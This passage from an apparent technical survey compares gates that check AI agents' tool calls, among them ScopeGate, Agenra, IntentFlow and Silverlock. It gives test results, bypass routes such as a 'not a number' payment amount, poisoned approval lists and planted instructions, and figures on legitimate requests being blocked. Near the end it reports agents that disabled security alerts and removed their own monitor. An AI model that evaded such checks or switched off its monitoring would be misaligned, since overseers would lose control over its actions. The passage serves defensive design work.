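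The ratings are Errico's judgement, not measurements. The specification puts more weight on having the context to judge an action than on being hard to bypass. It lets a product that works only as an SDK claim compliance, but not one that works only in the kernel, because the kernel product cannot judge an action in context. Compliance therefore does not guarantee that agents have no way around the check. The specification is also inconsistent about failure. Its requirements forbid a mode that skips the policy check, but its description of the SDK placement says that developers can configure it to fail open.

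A company that subscribes to a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT, controls neither the agent's code nor its network, so it needs the vendor to run a hook before every action and wait for the answer. Errico rules out hooks that let the action start while the check is still running. If the vendor offers no suitable hook, the company can still put checks on its own tools and data. It cannot check what the agent does with other services, so the third premise fails for those actions from the company's point of view.

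### Permission to use a tool and permission for a particular call

A gate may approve a tool without checking how the agent uses it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use. By default, none of them checked whether the values in a particular call were allowed, so an agent that could issue refunds could choose the amount and the recipient.

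In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed model output containing a request to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the request on a mock payment system. A gate called ScopeGate blocked the same request because the account was not on the shop's approved list. ScopeGate also blocks unlisted tools, payments above a limit and, for tools that need one, requests without a key that prevents accidental repeats. If the check produces an error, ScopeGate blocks the call.

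ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in one test, but a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing ten in a row (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that software uses for impossible results. The gate rejected amounts above the limit, but checking whether this value is above any limit always gives false, so the payment passed. The corrected version accepts only an ordinary number between zero and the limit. This matches Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what to permit instead of what to forbid.

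Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate inside the agent's own program. Errico rates this placement the easiest to bypass among those a company can run itself. The results are therefore evidence that ScopeGate judges the calls it receives well, but not that every call would reach it.

In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) reduce the risk of mistakes like the one with the amount by writing the decision-making part of their gate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Agenra checks that the text came from the step that removes private fields, that the address came from the designated directory, and that the agent has not already tried to send it. A failed attempt uses up the permission, because the message may have gone out anyway.

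The proofs cover these rules, but the checks also depend on the Python code around the Lean core passing on each call correctly, the application sending every relevant action through the gate, and each tool doing only what its description declares. In one test, the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, and Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion. A company would still need network or kernel controls to stop actions from bypassing such a gate. The verified core adds little delay. Sequences of three to five calls took about 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds in total, roughly twice as long as with an ordinary Python version.

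### What a request does not reveal

A gate can check every value in a call and still lack the information needed to tell whether those values match the user's intent. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address is real and comes from a trusted source, but it isn't the one the user meant.

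The researchers built 50 cases of this kind. A gate that checked only where each value came from let all 50 through. Their gate, IntentFlow, also compares each call with a record of what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 and allowed 50 similar legitimate requests. A stricter rule, which accepted a recipient or address only if the user had typed it, blocked all 50 wrong calls but also 16 of the 50 legitimate ones.

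These results are probably the best case for IntentFlow, because the researchers supplied a correct record of each request. In normal use, a language model would have to extract that record from the user's words. When the researchers tried this on a different set of 400 tasks, none of the gate's decisions changed, but they note that those tasks were not a demanding test of the extraction. IntentFlow also does little to check message content. In the main benchmark, 24 of 32 attacks on content and similar fields succeeded, for instance by putting harmful text in an email to the right person.

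Sometimes whether an action is safe depends on what the agent did earlier. In one of Errico's examples, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to email a business partner, but sending the email after reading the records leaks them. The specification requires a gate to keep a history of each session and use it in later decisions. When the history leaves the action's purpose unclear, the gate can postpone the action until it has more information. *Kairos* proposes much the same, and the drawback is again that the work has to wait.

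Silverlock tries to make the question of purpose matter less. In the proposal's main example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's accounts every night. Once the report arrives, the gate closes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk before letting the agent read it. If somebody has planted an instruction in the accounts to send the full history to the support desk, the agent can no longer obey it. The agent can still post a summary to the finance team, but only in a fixed format with no free text.

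Once the restriction is triggered, the gate blocks every attempt by the agent to contact support, so it doesn't have to work out the reason for each one. The drawback is that it would also block honest questions. Somebody also has to decide in advance which data should trigger the restriction, and a mistake there would leave the agent able to contact support. Silverlock describes the design but doesn't test it.

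### Blocking legitimate work

Strict gates can block much useful work. Ameur and colleagues ran a separate test on the addresses of services that an agent connects to, using 30 attacks and 30 legitimate requests. The strict version of IntentFlow blocked every attack but allowed only 14 of the legitimate requests. A version that failed open let five attacks through and allowed no more legitimate requests than the strict one.

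A third version asked the user when it could not identify an address. It stopped every attack and allowed 28 of the 30 legitimate requests, but the researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly. People who see many harmless prompts tend to approve them without reading, as Silverlock says happened with the permission pop-ups in Windows. These results may therefore be realistic for a gate that rarely asks, but one that asks often would probably let some attacks through.

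A team whose work the gate keeps blocking will want looser rules, and loosening them safely is harder than it looks. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give a small example. An agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the gate searches its list of permissions in that order:

1. Under the original rules, the agent deletes A with the second permission and then B with the first.
2. Somebody widens the first permission so that it covers either file.
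3. The agent deletes A, and the gate charges this to the first permission because it now fits.
4. The agent tries to delete B, and the gate refuses because the remaining permission covers only A.

The looser rule breaks a task that used to work. It also lets the agent delete A twice, which nobody intended. A test that deletes B before A would still pass.

Agenra includes a tool that checks for such losses before a team installs a change. The researchers tried it on 51 revisions they had written. It approved all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that broke one. But a revision can keep every task working and still be unsafe. When the researchers raised the limit on sending the report from once to twice, the tool correctly indicated that no existing task would break, even though the agent could now send it twice with a second approval. A team therefore has to test separately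 for harmful actions that a change would allow.

Refusals can help a team find rules that are too strict. Silverlock suggests reviewing them alongside failed tasks and having a person approve any wider permissions, which would apply only to future tasks. Frequent refusals alone are weak evidence that a rule is too strict, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

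### When the gate fails or somebody changes it

A gate that fails closed can block every action that depends on it. In Khan's tests, tools did not run when SoundGate had never started or when Khan shut it down partway through. This is the right behaviour for an irreversible payment, but every team that shares the gate has to wait until it works again.

A company can run several copies. In a single trial on one computer, Khan ran three and forcibly stopped the one in charge. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action that the first had already released. With a simulated delay of 10 milliseconds between the copies, as there might be between data centres, a typical decision took 21.5 milliseconds.

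Several layers of checks can still share a weakness. In Silverlock's design, the harness and the network run separate checks, but both get the current policy from the same service. If that service goes down, both have to refuse requests, and if it sends out a bad policy, both may enforce it.

Anyone who can edit the policy can make the gate approve actions it would otherwise block. In the specification, Errico treats the AI model as untrustworthy but assumes that the stored policy and the people who write it can be trusted. Errico also says that none of the gate's guarantees hold if an attacker compromises the system it runs on. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy should come from a model, even indirectly. For example, if an agent drafted the list of approved payout accounts from its emails, an attacker could get an account onto the list by sending an email, and ScopeGate, working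 as designed, would approve the payment.

Agents may also change safety settings when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had switched off security alerts and another had removed its own monitor during coding jobs (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). The company should therefore keep a gate's settings on a system that the agent's account cannot change. It can test this by logging in with that account and trying to add an address to the approved list, restart the gate with a different policy, or approve a request that the gate is holding for a person to review.
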